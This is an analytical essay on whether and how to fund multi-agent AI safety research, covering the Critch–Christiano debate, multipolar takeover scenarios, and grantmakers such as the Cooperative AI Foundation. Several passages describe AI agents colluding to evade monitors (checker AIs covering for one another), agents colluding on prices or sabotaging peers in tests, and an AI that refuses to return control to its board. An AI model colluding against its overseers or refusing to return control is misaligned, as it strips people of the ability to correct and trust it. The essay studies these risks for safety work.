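A robust research agenda can be the best single choice even if it is second best in every future. Suppose one agenda is worth 10 in a unipolar future and 0 in a multipolar one, another is worth 0 in a unipolar future and 10 in a multipolar one, and a robust agenda is worth 6 in both. If the two futures are equally likely, each specialised agenda is worth 5 on average, so the robust one is better. It is the best choice when the chance of a multipolar future is between 40% and 60%. If that chance is 80%, the agenda specialised for a multipolar future is better, with an average value of 8.

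But a funder can usually support more than one agenda. If returns are constant, spending half the budget on each specialised agenda yields 5 in either future, less than the robust agenda's 6. If returns grow with the square root of funding, half the budget produces 71% of an agenda's value, so the split yields 7.1 in either future, and the budget as a whole is robust even though neither agenda is. The faster returns diminish, the less value a funder should give up for robustness within a single project.

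Robust agendas also tend to attract people, who can join without first deciding whether there will be one powerful AI or many. Interpretability had 122 full-time equivalents in the September 2025 count, compared with 11 for multi-agent alignment. Large laboratories fund much of the interpretability work. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved towards practical problems, much as Anthropic's did.

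If returns are logarithmic and the chance of a multipolar future is 60%, the next person does as much good in interpretability as in multi-agent safety only if interpretability is about 6.7 times as important as multi-agent safety is in multipolar futures. To match safe Pareto improvements, which 2.5 people work on, interpretability would have to be about 29 times as important. The second figure is less reliable because the logarithmic rule tends to exaggerate the value of joining a tiny field. Still, it shows that crowding can cancel much of the advantage of research that is useful however many AI systems there are.

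The best opportunities may be neglected problems within the research agendas that pay off however many AI systems there are. Laboratories already have strong reasons to look for deception in their own models and to make their own training cheaper. They have much less reason to build a collusion monitor that works across several companies' agents, or to publish a cheap alignment method in a form their weakest competitor could use.

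## Is work aimed at a multipolar future a good bet or a distraction?

Work aimed at a multipolar future is a good bet if some dangers would remain after alignment succeeds and nobody else would deal with them in time. It is a distraction if aligned AIs would deal with them anyway, or if misaligned AIs, however many there were, would unite against people. The most detailed argument about this is in the comments on two posts that Critch published in November 2020 and March 2021. His main critic was Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who thinks that aligning each AI with its own user (single/single alignment) would prevent most multipolar disasters. Evidence since then supports parts of what both sides argued.

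### Does better alignment mainly bring release forward?

Critch wrote the 2020 post largely because he thought single/single alignment was not enough for humanity to survive. Companies already pay for much of this research, since customers don't want an AI that misunderstands them or fails in unfamiliar conditions. He thought companies release a product once its reliability passes a threshold, so more research mostly leads to an earlier release.

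Christiano thought companies trade reliability against other qualities. In his example, a company releases a product when the product's reliability and speed add up to a high enough total.

Suppose reliability and speed both start at 60 and improve by 5 points a year, and extra research doubles the pace for reliability:

| Release rule | Without the extra research | With the extra research |
|---|---|---|
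| Reliability reaches 75 (Critch) | After 3 years, with reliability 75 and speed 75 | After 1.5 years, with reliability 75 and speed 67.5 |
| Reliability plus speed reaches 150 (Christiano) | After 3 years, with reliability 75 and speed 75 | After 2 years, with reliability 80 and speed 70 |

The extra research brings release forward under both rules, but under Christiano's rule it also adds 5 points of reliability. Whether that added reliability is worth losing a year depends on how people would have used the year, for example to write regulations for the technology.

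Critch's argument also assumes that companies would set the threshold high enough to prevent a catastrophe caused by misalignment. Another commenter doubted this, because an AI could pass a company's internal review, avoid immediate lawsuits and still be dangerous.

### Research that makes rules possible

Critch thought technical research could do the most for survival by preparing for "governance demands", meaning social and political pressure for AI to meet standards such as being fair or not causing extinction. A company can easily dismiss a demand as impossible if the methods for meeting it are ten years of research away, but this is harder if they are one year away and harder still if they already exist. He therefore wanted computer scientists to predict these demands and start publishing solutions early. The commenter who doubted the threshold used this argument to support alignment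 research, since better alignment methods would make it easier for governments to demand safer products.

Christiano agreed that society would need better institutions but doubted that computer scientists were the best people to improve them. He preferred to work on the institutions directly, or to make AI better at tasks that help guide society. He thought that coordination among reasonably aligned AIs was very similar to coordination among people, and that helping existing institutions coordinate was therefore generally more valuable than multi-agent reinforcement learning or computational social choice. Critch thought that coordination among AIs was different in kind from coordination among people, and that technical ideas could also help human institutions. His example was the blockchain, which lets people make contracts that software enforces.

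A commenter who had worked for a medical equipment company noted that regulators already make such companies document every step of development, and can keep a product off the market if the process isn't good enough. Governments could require the same of AI companies without any new technical research. Research is more useful for requirements that nobody can yet meet, such as reliably checking for collusion among several companies' agents.

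Another commenter asked why anyone should rely entirely on "plan A", solving alignment, when "plan B" was relatively neglected. The commenter argued that experiments with groups of learning agents might reveal a damaging form of coordination that a new regulation could prevent, and that nobody could rule this out before doing the research. Christiano replied that he didn't favour relying entirely on plan A. He wanted to know why Critch thought plan B was much more important even apart from its neglect.

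The plan B reply is easier to defend than Critch's position. In the earlier worked example, only about a tenth of the researchers should do multi-agent work, but one more researcher would do about seven times as much good there as in alignment. Someone can therefore support plan B while thinking that plan A is far more important. Critch went further and wrote that contributions to alignment were generally unhelpful to existential safety, which is plausible only if companies would do enough alignment research by themselves.

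### Harm that no single agent drives

Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes how humanity could die out without any one person or AI being the cause. A process is robust if it tends to continue when somebody interferes with part of it, and agent-agnostic if it matters little who carries out which step. Critch's example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up. Different people may lead at different times. It can be easier to stop one person from going by changing the whole group's mind than by persuading that person alone.

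His main story, the Production Web, begins when companies buy software that can do most of a manager's job. Companies that automate less fall behind. The automated companies trade more and more with one another and eventually can make almost anything without human workers. The workers get generous retirement packages and everyone gets cheap goods, so it is hard to show in court that the companies are doing harm. By the time people realise that the companies aren't acting in humans' interests, people depend on the companies too much to shut them down. The companies gradually use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

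The details can change without changing the ending, because competition to produce more is the robust process in every version. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate to keep up, and governments demand detailed reports from the companies. Some countries then attract business with looser rules, and stricter countries have to relax theirs or fall behind.

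A shorter story, the Flash War, involves two countries that each threaten to annihilate the other if attacked. One country's detection system malfunctions and starts a war that kills everyone. Human supervisors don't prevent the war if they have orders to retaliate and the system gives them false information. More accurate detectors would reduce the risk, but so would a way for the two countries to step back from mutual threats.

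Critch thought that giving every AI a strong preference against pushing humanity aside would complement efforts to reduce competitive pressure and make companies deal with one another more cooperatively. He added that some robust processes are good. For example, competition among providers of AI regulation might help rules keep up with the technology.

### Would aligned AIs let it happen?

Christiano asked where in the Production Web scenario an aligned company would go wrong. Such a company would also automate, trade and produce as much as it could, but it would use the proceeds to benefit its shareholders. If oxygen ran short, its AI would work as hard to secure oxygen for them as to secure electricity for its machines.

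Critch answered with the example of an AI chief executive that at first checks its decisions with the board. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to hold fewer, even after the AI warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely. Every company's board wishes the others would stop cutting meetings, but they can't reach an agreement. Christiano replied that an AI that keeps its board happy from day to day while drifting away from what the board really wants is a standard example of misalignment. He thinks alignment research is the easiest way to make this trade-off less severe.

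Another participant suggested that the disagreement might depend on how much work the check-ins take. If a small team can do one in a couple of days, the AI starts out only slightly misaligned, and it is reasonable to blame competition for what follows. If a check-in takes a large share of the effort that went into training the AI, Christiano's description fits better.

Part of the dispute is about the word "alignment". In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (November 2026), Gerrit Großmann imagines an AI that invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. If transformers later contributed to severe harm, someone could call that AI misaligned in hindsight, although it had done what people wanted at the time. To avoid this, Großmann would judge an AI against intentions that people fix in advance. By that standard, an AI chief executive was aligned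 if it warned its board, followed the board's instructions and would return control on request. The boards' failure to agree was then a separate problem. An AI that would refuse to return control was misaligned all along.

Critch and Christiano also disagreed about how much a company loses by continuing to serve people. Christiano thought it would lose very little. He imagined someone who saves 95% of their income in an economy where the average is 99%, and estimated that this person's share of the world's wealth would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. If wealth grows in proportion to the savings rate, the share falls by about a third.

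Critch worried about a larger handicap, because companies that consult people decide more slowly. The saver in Christiano's example grows about 4% more slowly than the rest of the economy. If companies that keep people in charge grew 25% more slowly, they would lose nine-tenths of their share over the same period. The size of this growth penalty matters a great deal, and neither had a measurement of it.

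Critch also expected the most production-focused parts of rival countries to cooperate better than the countries themselves do. Christiano asked why American and Chinese manufacturers would share their methods, since a company that did so would lose business. Critch suggested that two automated monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both gained from it, but he and Christiano did not resolve the question in this exchange.

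Another commenter thought a handful of governments could stop the Production Web. At the time, the world economy was more than $130 trillion, of which the United States, its NATO allies and Japan accounted for more than $40 trillion and China for more than $14 trillion. The commenter argued that if honest AI advisers warned these countries' leaders that unregulated AI would kill them along with everyone else, the leaders would have the motive and the power to act. The commenter concluded that reasonably effective single/single alignment would remove well over half of the risk.

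Critch was less confident. He saw a 10% or greater chance this century that competing cultures would gradually give up control of their technology until humanity died out, and about a 3% chance at most of a takeover by a single power. According to a further comment, an optimist expects governments to treat the danger as they have treated nuclear war, which they have so far avoided, while a pessimist expects something more like climate policy.

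By the end, Critch and Christiano agreed that the world would be safer if people reached mutually beneficial deals more often, and that some AI research should aim at this. Christiano accepted that an aligned AI isn't automatically good at bargaining, and Critch accepted that, for a given release date, better alignment is good and complements better cooperation. Critch mainly wanted to recruit people who would otherwise have worked on making AI more capable. He wasn't asking alignment researchers to change fields unless they were naturally interested.

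### If misaligned AIs would unite

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, doubt that several misaligned AIs would be safer for people than one. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the book's online supplement, they say it isn't obvious to them whether there will be one dominant AI or several. But they argue that several AIs could cooperate with one another and leave people out, for example by building a single successor to pursue a combination of their goals or by merging their minds. *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?* adds that pitting AIs against one another because nobody knows how to align them "sounds pretty crazy on its face".

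*A Common Sense Case for Mutually Misaligned AGIs Allying* defends the same conclusion without assuming that AIs can inspect one another's code. European colonial powers fought one another for centuries, yet they often cut their local allies out of the deals they reached. AIs could similarly leave people out of their deals even while in conflict with one another.

If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the outcome depends on alignment however many AIs there are. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's hope that humanity could survive as a junior member of a coalition would then look much weaker. The case for bargaining research would too, because AIs that can design a joint successor should rarely fight by mistake.

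However, this argument is about superintelligences. Less capable AIs might still fight by mistake, as Clifton warned, and while people held much of the power, those AIs would have reason to cooperate with them and obey their laws. The argument also matters less if some AIs are aligned, because having several could then save people. Beren (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, compares a rogue AI to a criminal in a society that mostly works. If defence is at least as strong as attack and enough AIs are aligned, they can contain the rogue and shut it down.

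Current AIs offer only weak evidence about how readily AIs would cooperate with one another. In a 2026 blog post, Goedecke observed that language models don't seem to treat one another well by default, and that the instructions they write for their own subagents can be brutal. But he also quoted one of the OpenAI agents that attacked another company during a test. The agent wrote, "Help peer, but our task doesn't benefit", and then considered what the group might gain. Those agents came from one developer and were taking the same test, which probably made cooperation easier than it would be for AIs from rival companies.

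### If nobody can guarantee alignment

Großmann argues that alignment is badly defined, impossible to guarantee in general, and insufficient even if achieved. People's values conflict and change, and AI may help to change them. He cites proofs that no general procedure can determine whether a sufficiently complex AI will meet an alignment requirement on every possible input. He acknowledges that these results concern the worst case and that narrower systems may be easier to check. The paper's title is therefore stronger than its argument, which doesn't rule out that alignment research could greatly reduce risk.

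Großmann replies that even rare failures can add up when people use an AI millions of times. Critch had made a similar point in 2020. Each operation has to be 99.99994% safe for there to be even a 55% chance that a million of them will all be safe. Reliability this high is necessary if a single failure could cause a catastrophe. But if most failures are small and reversible, society can tolerate many more of them, as banks tolerate some fraud.

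His argument that alignment isn't enough resembles Critch's, but he gives more ordinary examples. Suppose millions of people each ask an AI to help them comment on a government proposal. Every AI does what its user wants, and together they overwhelm an office that expected a few hundred comments. Harm can also come from feedback loops. If police send more officers to a district, they observe more crime there, and software that learns from their records may then send even more officers.

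Großmann doesn't think aligning groups of AIs would solve the problem, because an aligned group can still cause harm when it meets other groups and institutions. He would spend money now on making society more resilient, which includes monitoring the effects of AI after release, preparing developers and institutions to respond together, and holding the people who deploy agents responsible for what the agents do. These proposals are closer to Christiano's preference for improving institutions than to research on training agents to cooperate.

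Beren is more hopeful about imperfect alignment in a multipolar future, because people could learn from one AI's failures and do better with the next. He thinks the alignment researchers of 2015 would almost certainly have failed to align GPT-4 without having seen it or its predecessors, but a few years of trial and error with earlier models produced methods that worked reasonably well. He also says competition could undo this progress, because AIs that devote everything to copying themselves would outgrow those that spend some effort on people. AIs that learn from one another could also drift away from human values, even if nothing pushed them in a particular direction.

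The lesson about trial and error applies to multi-agent research too. Most alignment work from before language models doesn't obviously apply to them, and early studies of game-playing agents may become just as outdated. Experiments on the agents that companies now use are less likely to become obsolete, though they still could.

### Disagreements about facts and about values

Most of these disagreements are about facts, and several have gained evidence since 2021:

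| Question | Evidence since 2021 | Whom it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Would safety researchers continue to neglect multi-agent problems? | Published estimates from 2025 and 2026 range from 11 full-time workers to an upper limit of 50 | Critch, who expected at least three to five more years of neglect |
| Does aligning each agent make a group safe? | Groups often became safer with newer models, but not reliably | Both, in part |
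| Do companies release AI at a fixed level of reliability? | Working alone, Claude Opus 4.5 scored higher on ethics than Opus 4.1 on all three tasks in Shen and colleagues' study | Christiano, weakly |
| Can AIs take over the research on cooperation? | In April 2026, models were mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements | Critch, for now |
| Would misaligned AIs unite against people? | Agents have colluded in some tests and sabotaged one another in others | Neither side |

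The evidence on release decisions is weak because it covers only two models from one company. A company might also raise its threshold as customers trust AI with more important work, in which case reliability would rise even if Critch were right. A better test would be whether companies that finished their safety work early released the product at once or used the time to improve it further.

The experiments on groups support Christiano's view that ordinary alignment work helps more than Critch suggested. But few of them involved agents with rival owners, whereas the Production Web is about companies with competing interests.

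Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same facts. Suppose an alignment project lowers the chance of extinction by one percentage point, and a project on AI conflict lowers the chance of something worse than extinction by a tenth of a point. The conflict project is better only if the worse outcome is considered more than ten times as bad as extinction. People also disagree about whether an earlier release would be bad, since those who expect great benefits from AI may welcome it.

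Critch and Christiano also discussed whose interests count. Critch said that many people already feel used by their employers, in ways that have little to do with their own values. Christiano replied that this shows the economy serving some people better than others, which is a different problem from companies failing their own shareholders. People who care mainly about survival can set the distribution of power aside, but those who think a future that serves only shareholders would also be a failure have a reason to fund research on accountability and group decisions, even if aligned AIs would prevent every disaster in Critch's stories.

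## Could research on AI cooperation do harm?

It could, mainly if the AIs turn out to be misaligned. Misaligned AIs could use their skill at cooperation to act against people, and better ways of coordinating agents could lead companies to deploy large groups of them sooner. Even aligned AIs could use the ability to make binding commitments to threaten one another. A funder preparing for a multipolar future has to subtract these harms from the benefits, because research that makes one future worse doesn't work as a hedge. The harms come mostly from research that expands what AIs can do together. Research on detecting collusion, for example, is much less likely to backfire.

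In their 2022 case for research on AI conflict, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni noted that better cooperation could help AIs collude at people's expense. They said an overall assessment should count such downsides, but that this analysis was beyond the scope of their posts.

### Cooperation that leaves people out

Cooperative AI, as Clifton and colleagues describe it, helps agents get more of what they already want rather than making them kinder, so whether outsiders benefit depends on what the agents want. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe et al., 2020) points out that better cooperation by definition helps the members of a group but can hurt everyone else. Reputation systems on illegal online markets help criminals find reliable partners, and bidders who cooperate can rig an auction. Societies forbid cartels and cheating in exams because competition among the people involved protects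 everyone else.

Some plans for controlling AI also rely on AIs not cooperating with one another. Suppose a developer uses two AIs to check a third, and each checker misses 10% of harmful actions. If their mistakes are independent, only 1% get past both, but if all three AIs cover for one another, every harmful action could get through. An AI that can't rely on the others has to account for the risk that one of them will report it. Kosoy remarked that if alignment is flawed, it may be better for AIs to be bad at coordinating.

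The same worry partly explains why Critch gave multi-agent reinforcement learning only 2 out of 10 for helpfulness. He thought even the projects he liked best, which could prevent conflicts that harm bystanders, might help fleets of machines collude and exclude people. People could gradually lose influence, and machines that cooperate better and faster might eventually replace them entirely.

Cooperation between AIs could also protect people. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) argues that cooperative AIs should be better at joining forces to restrain one that seeks power. This would work only if enough of them were on people's side and could recognise the one that wasn't. Being good at cooperation would also help a power-seeking AI recruit allies.

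### Fleets of agents sooner

Critch gave the research a low score mainly because it would mostly help companies deploy fleets of machines. Suppose a delivery company is holding back a fleet of robots because they keep blocking one another. A researcher who solves that problem makes each robot safer, but also removes the company's reason to wait. If the harm per robot falls by 30% and the company then deploys twice as many, total harm rises by 40%.

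This resembles Critch's argument that making AI more reliable mostly leads companies to release it sooner, and a similar reply applies. Companies already use millions of AI agents, so one more philanthropic grant may hardly change when they deploy the next million. But if companies would soon have found the funded method themselves, the grant's benefit is also small.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's grant rules exclude much of the research most likely to speed up the deployment of AI agents, though that is not their purpose. The charity says in *Research Grants 2025* (2025) that it is unlikely to fund research aimed at commercially valuable results, because such research can usually attract other money. It is also less interested in agents that all share one goal, since it believes the most important failures occur between agents with different goals. Some projects that could speed up deployment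 would still qualify, such as software that lets rival companies' agents trust one another's contracts. This software concerns agents with different goals, and it could bring large networks of agents into use much sooner.

### Promises and threats

Commitments can solve the prisoner's dilemma. If one player binds itself to cooperate if and only if the other does, the second player must choose between mutual cooperation and mutual betrayal, and cooperation is better for both.

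The ability to make binding commitments also makes extortion possible. Suppose AI A demands 30 units from AI B and threatens an attack that would lose A 10 units and B 50. If A can't bind itself, B can ignore the threat, because A would only lose by carrying it out. If A can bind itself to attack after a refusal, B does better to give in, which transfers 30 units to A but creates nothing of value. If B had already bound itself to refuse, A's commitment would force it to attack, and the two would lose 60 units between them.

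Other cooperative skills can also be used to do harm. Dafoe and colleagues observe that understanding another agent helps to find a deal it will accept, but also to find its weaknesses. An agent that learns to send believable messages and detect lies is also learning to deceive. Someone who knows how to design institutions that support cooperation may also be able to design ones that enforce obedience.

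Removing every coercive ability would also damage cooperation, because much cooperation depends on punishment. A contract works partly because each side accepts a penalty for breaking it. Dafoe and colleagues add that competition between groups is a very good way to teach cooperation within them, so it may be hard to train agents to cooperate without also training them to compete.

### Would the harms cancel out?

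Dafoe and colleagues hypothesize, as a baseline, that large gains in cooperative skill tend to be good overall if they are spread broadly. One of their reasons is that cooperation directly benefits those who cooperate, while harm to outsiders is a side effect. If nearly everyone gets the skill, the benefits will often be larger.

They also expect gains in coercive skill to cancel out, as when two chess players both take lessons and neither gains much on the other. This argument works best for coercion that only transfers wealth. For more destructive kinds, they rely on deterrence, arguing that countries with nuclear weapons have become much more careful with one another. Finally, they cite cells forming animals and tribes forming states as signs that large cooperative groups tend to outdo small parasitic ones.

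All three reasons are more reassuring if people share in the gains. If AIs get much better at cooperating while people improve only slightly, people will be at a disadvantage, like the chess player who didn't take lessons. Larger groups have also often absorbed or displaced smaller ones, so their success benefits only those they include. The hypothesis is therefore a better argument for tools that help people and their AIs cooperate than for training AIs to cooperate among themselves.

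### How likely does alignment have to be?

The earlier allocation model assumed that multi-agent work is useless at worst. To allow for harm, suppose a cooperation project does 1 unit of good in a multipolar future if the AIs are aligned, and h units of harm if they are not. If p is the chance that they are aligned, the project's expected value in that future is:

p − h(1 − p)

This is above zero when:

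p > h ÷ (1 + h)

If h is 0.5, meaning the harm would be half as large as the benefit, the chance of alignment has to be above one third. If h is 2, it has to be above two thirds. A funder who puts the chance at 40% would expect a gain of 0.1 units in the first case and a loss of 0.8 in the second.

A project also has to do more good than the same money would do in alignment, which is a higher bar. In the earlier example, 600 people were available, the chance of a multipolar future was 60%, and multi-agent work had a weight of 0.2. If that weight applies only when the AIs are aligned, and both benefit and harm have logarithmic returns, the best number of people for cooperation research is:

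| Chance the AIs are aligned | No harm (h = 0) | h = 0.5 | h = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 27 | 7 | 0 |
| 60% | 40 | 27 | 0 |
| 80% | 53 | 46 | 27 |

With p at 40% and h at 0.5, the research is worth doing, but ten people are already slightly too many.

The possibility of harm also makes alignment research more valuable. Raising p by ten percentage points adds 0.1 units to the project's value if the project can do no harm, but 0.3 units if h is 2. So a funder who wants to support cooperation research but worries that h is large has a reason to fund alignment research first.

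The answer depends on how many of the AIs must be aligned for better cooperation to help people. If five AIs each have an independent 80% chance of being aligned, the chance that all five are is only 33%, just below the threshold for h = 0.5, while the chance that at least three are is 94%. So the project looks bad if a single misaligned AI could turn better cooperation against people, and good if an aligned majority could use it to contain the others.

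Nobody has measured h, and it could be negative. Suppose that if the AIs are misaligned, a project lowers people's chance of staying in control by two percentage points but also lowers the chance of a war worse than extinction by one point. The project does harm in that future only if preventing such a war is worth less than twice as much as staying in control. Funders who care most about the worst outcomes could reasonably support the project whatever the chance of alignment.

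Yudkowsky and Soares's view that superintelligent AIs would cooperate anyway doesn't change the threshold much. If the AIs would learn to cooperate without help, today's research adds little to either the harm or the benefit. The threshold depends on the ratio of the two, so if both shrink by nine-tenths, the threshold stays the same and the research matters less.

### Favouring skills that are hard to misuse

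One reply to these objections is to choose research that improves cooperation more than it improves the ability to harm others. The Cooperative AI Foundation calls this differential progress. It wants abilities that raise welfare in many settings to advance faster than dual-use abilities, which also help an agent deceive, manipulate or disempower others.

Suppose one project would raise cooperative ability by 10 points and coercive ability by 2, while another would raise them by 15 and 12. If a point of coercion does as much harm as a point of cooperation does good, the first project has a net benefit of 8 points and the second only 3, although the second does more for cooperation.

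Dafoe and colleagues suggest some abilities that may favour cooperation over coercion. An agent can ignore non-binding messages, so a channel for them is hard to use against it. Trusted mediators and tamper-resistant hardware help agents tell the truth more than they help agents lie. Commitments that need every party's consent, such as contracts, may be safer than one-sided ones, because the victim of a threat wouldn't agree to one that enforced it.

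These suggestions deal with coercion much better than with collusion. In Anthropic's pricing game, the sellers needed only a private message channel to agree on minimum prices. Two companies' agents could also both consent to a contract that harms their customers. To guard against collusion, a funder has to ask who is outside the agreement and whether they, or a regulator, can see it.

The form of a commitment isn't a reliable guide to whether it is harmful either. Under the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, each member state commits separately to give its electoral votes to the winner of the US popular vote once enough other states have done the same. These commitments are one-sided, but together they work like a joint agreement. A rule against funding research on one-sided commitments would exclude research on useful mechanisms like this one.

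Critch thought agent foundations theory could help someone build a powerful decision-making system in which people have no role. He recommended applying its insights to interpretability, fairness, accountability and group decisions, and was less sure about using them to speed up AI in general. But once the theory is public, its discoverers can't control how others use it.

Whether differential progress is possible remains an open question. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity, invites proposals to investigate it in *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities*, and says that measures which separate desirable from undesirable uses of an ability would be especially valuable. It has also given 639,830 Swedish kronor to Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, for a project in 2025–26. The foundation says she will develop ways to measure the abilities behind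 coercion, some of which are also essential for cooperation, and model the risks at different levels of ability. Scores like the 10 and 2 above are guesses until such measurements exist.

The charity also distinguishes what an AI can do from what it tends to do. Making an AI less spiteful changes its tendencies without giving it a new skill, so the result should be harder to misuse. A general tendency to help other agents is riskier, because some of those agents may want help with something harmful.

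Funders can also ask applicants about harm directly. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Assessment Criteria* includes risk among its five criteria. Reviewers consider whether a project might contribute to more dangerous systems and whether the applicants are managing that risk properly. *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, a call the foundation issued jointly with other funders in 2026, lists eight considerations, none of which mentions harm from the research itself. Individual funders can add conditions to a grant, but a question in the application would reach every applicant before they had designed the project.

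### Studying failures before building remedies

Researchers can also find out how groups of AIs fail before trying to make them cooperate better. An experiment that shows when agents collude gives those agents no new skill, and it may reveal that a proposed remedy would make collusion easier.

The 2026 joint call leans this way. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* lists its four priorities: realistic test environments, the science of how networks of agents behave and fail, stress tests of the systems that handle identity, reputation and commitments, and methods of oversight. Someone could still misuse some of the results. A company could train agents in a test environment built to evaluate them, and an attacker could use a detailed report of a weakness. Researchers can reduce the second risk by reporting a weakness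 to the people who can fix it before publishing.

Waiting could also do harm, because if AIs will be making binding commitments within two years, researchers who spend both years cataloguing failures will have no remedy to offer. The case for waiting is therefore strongest for remedies that would give AIs new abilities, and weak for simple ones such as putting one agent in charge of safety.

Unlike cooperation research, work on detecting collusion is probably most valuable when AIs are misaligned, so it can offset some of the risk. Suppose a detection project does 0.2 units of good if the AIs are aligned and 0.6 if they are not. Together with a cooperation project whose h is 0.5, it does 1.2 units of good in the first case and 0.1 in the second. The pair does some good either way, as long as the companies running the agents use the detector.

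## How do funders support multi-agent safety, and on what reasoning?

Funding for multi-agent safety comes from one small specialist foundation, a few themed programmes and occasional grants from general AI safety funds. Most of these funders argue that agents from different organisations are starting to interact, and that companies won't pay for all the research this requires. None of the funders compared here describes its spending as a hedge against being wrong about the number of powerful AIs.

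### The joint call of June 2026

In June 2026, four organisations offered up to $10 million for research on groups of AI agents that serve different people or organisations. The funders were Google DeepMind, the science philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation, and ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research. Google's charitable arm, Google.org, supports the call for proposals. Applicants could request up to $300,000 for exploratory work, or $300,000 to $1 million for larger projects, over one or two years.

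The funders expected to announce the winners in autumn 2026. In late November, the Cooperative AI Foundation listed the call among its closed applications, and its announcements included no awards.

Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) explains why the company funds this work. It says that most safety tests examine one model at a time, but millions of agents from different organisations will soon negotiate and trade with one another, creating problems that "no single lab can solve". The Cooperative AI Foundation is more cautious about the present, noting that most groups of agents still work for one principal and that groups serving different principals are only beginning to appear.

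The funders treat realistic test environments as the bottleneck among the call's four research areas, because results in the other three are hard to compare without them. They want simulations in which agents built on leading models interact for long periods, with tools, memory and limited money. Such simulations are expensive (Paliskara and colleagues used 46 million tokens per run), so the funders also welcome work on smaller models that could stand in for the leading ones.

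The funders want researchers in the science of agent networks to find out whether dangerous abilities can appear suddenly as a group of agents grows or gains new tools. Infrastructure researchers would stress-test the systems that agents use to identify one another and make agreements. Both tasks are harder for AIs than for people because an agent can be in many places at once. Oversight researchers would look for ways to trace a failure to the agent that started it, or to slow down a network when it becomes unstable.

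### The philanthropic-fit test

The Cooperative AI Foundation and its partners include "philanthropic fit" among the call's eight criteria, meaning they consider whether a clear failure of markets, coordination or incentives makes companies unlikely to solve the problem.

Research on how one bank's faulty agent could set off errors at other banks would pass this test. A study that cost $500,000 and was worth $40,000 to each of 50 banks would be worth $2 million in total, but no single bank would pay for it. Research on detecting collusion among pricing agents would also pass, but research on stopping one company's agents from overwriting each other's work would not.

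The test has two weaknesses. It covers only what companies would do, so a project could pass even if a university already had a government grant for the same work. Companies also decline to pay for useless research, so passing doesn't show that a project is worth doing. The other criteria, which include potential impact and scientific quality, are needed to judge that.

The Cooperative AI Foundation and its partners also published a long list of topics they won't support. They exclude solutions that need one principal to control every agent, so the safety lead that worked for Srinivasan and colleagues wouldn't qualify. This is consistent with the earlier evidence that companies can afford such fixes themselves. The funders also exclude work that mainly makes agents more capable, including better at cooperating in general, unless it has a clear safety motive. This partly addresses the worry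 that cooperation research could backfire, although applicants can usually find a safety motive to cite.

Other exclusions have little to do with market failure. The funders won't support work on AI that helps people cooperate, on unequal access to agents, or on the concentration of power. No company has an obvious reason to pay for research on the concentration of power, so such research would probably pass the philanthropic-fit test, but the funders regard it as a separate agenda. They also exclude purely conceptual work, and simple games with no credible route to realistic agents. Such a route would be hard to show for much of the theory of safe Pareto improvements.

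### The Cooperative AI Foundation

The Cooperative AI Foundation began in 2021 with a $15 million commitment from Macroscopic Ventures, a nonprofit then under a different name. According to EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures*, the nonprofit aims to reduce existential risks from conflict and from malicious use of AI, and to improve the welfare of AI systems. It gave about $30 million in grants in 2025.

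The foundation chooses projects by importance, neglectedness and tractability. It judges neglectedness by whether the work would probably happen anyway. This is broader than the philanthropic-fit test because it considers universities and other funders as well as companies. The foundation looks for improvements over the next 10 to 20 years or longer.

By July 2025 the Cooperative AI Foundation had published 17 research grants and had four more to publish. The 17 were worth about $3.7 million at rough exchange rates, or a quarter of the original commitment, which also has to pay for staff, contests, summer schools and fellowships. The two largest grants were $500,000 each. One helped set up Vincent Conitzer's laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University, and the other paid for Stanford researchers to model how people judge whether one agent is helping or hindering another. A University of Washington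 project received $293,574 to study how self-interested agents develop norms for sharing a common resource.

Several of the Cooperative AI Foundation's own grants would probably fall outside the joint call. Harvard researchers received $233,264 to work out how one AI should combine the wishes of many people, and $213,707 to help human negotiators in humanitarian crises. SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, received 373,000 kronor to study how interacting agents might threaten international security, mainly to inform diplomats. The foundation also gave £74,344 to a Center on Long-Term Risk researcher to study how training gives an AI unintended goals such as spite. That project would qualify for the joint call only if it also tested what happens in a group.

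It is hard to tell how much this funding has improved safety. Tilli (2025), in *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report*, reported £657,000 in new grants for 2024 and said that the foundation's work typically takes years to have a measurable effect. The available figures mostly describe activity. For example, a 2023 contest supported by a $134,175 grant drew 672 entries from 117 teams. That shows interest in the subject, but the teams may have returned to their usual research afterward.

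The Cooperative AI Foundation is now reconsidering its direction. *Chief Executive Officer*, its job advertisement from spring 2026, says that advanced agents are entering society much sooner than expected, and that the foundation's activities, research priorities and even its idea of cooperative AI may need to change. A foundation that plans 10 to 20 years ahead has good reason to worry about agents arriving early. *CAIF Appoints First CEO* (Fernández Ashman, 2026) announced the appointment of Brigit Goebelbecker, who had worked on strategy at the UK's AI Security Institute for two years and was due to start in October.

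The new chief executive also has to find more donors. Much of the specialist field depends on Macroscopic Ventures, as the foundation does, and could shrink quickly if that donor withdrew its support. Eight of the 11 people in the September 2025 count of multi-agent researchers were in Conitzer's group, and EA Forum's *Polaris Ventures* records that Macroscopic separately committed $3 million to help establish his laboratory. Macroscopic has also funded the Center on Long-Term Risk.

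### ARIA and the Foresight Institute

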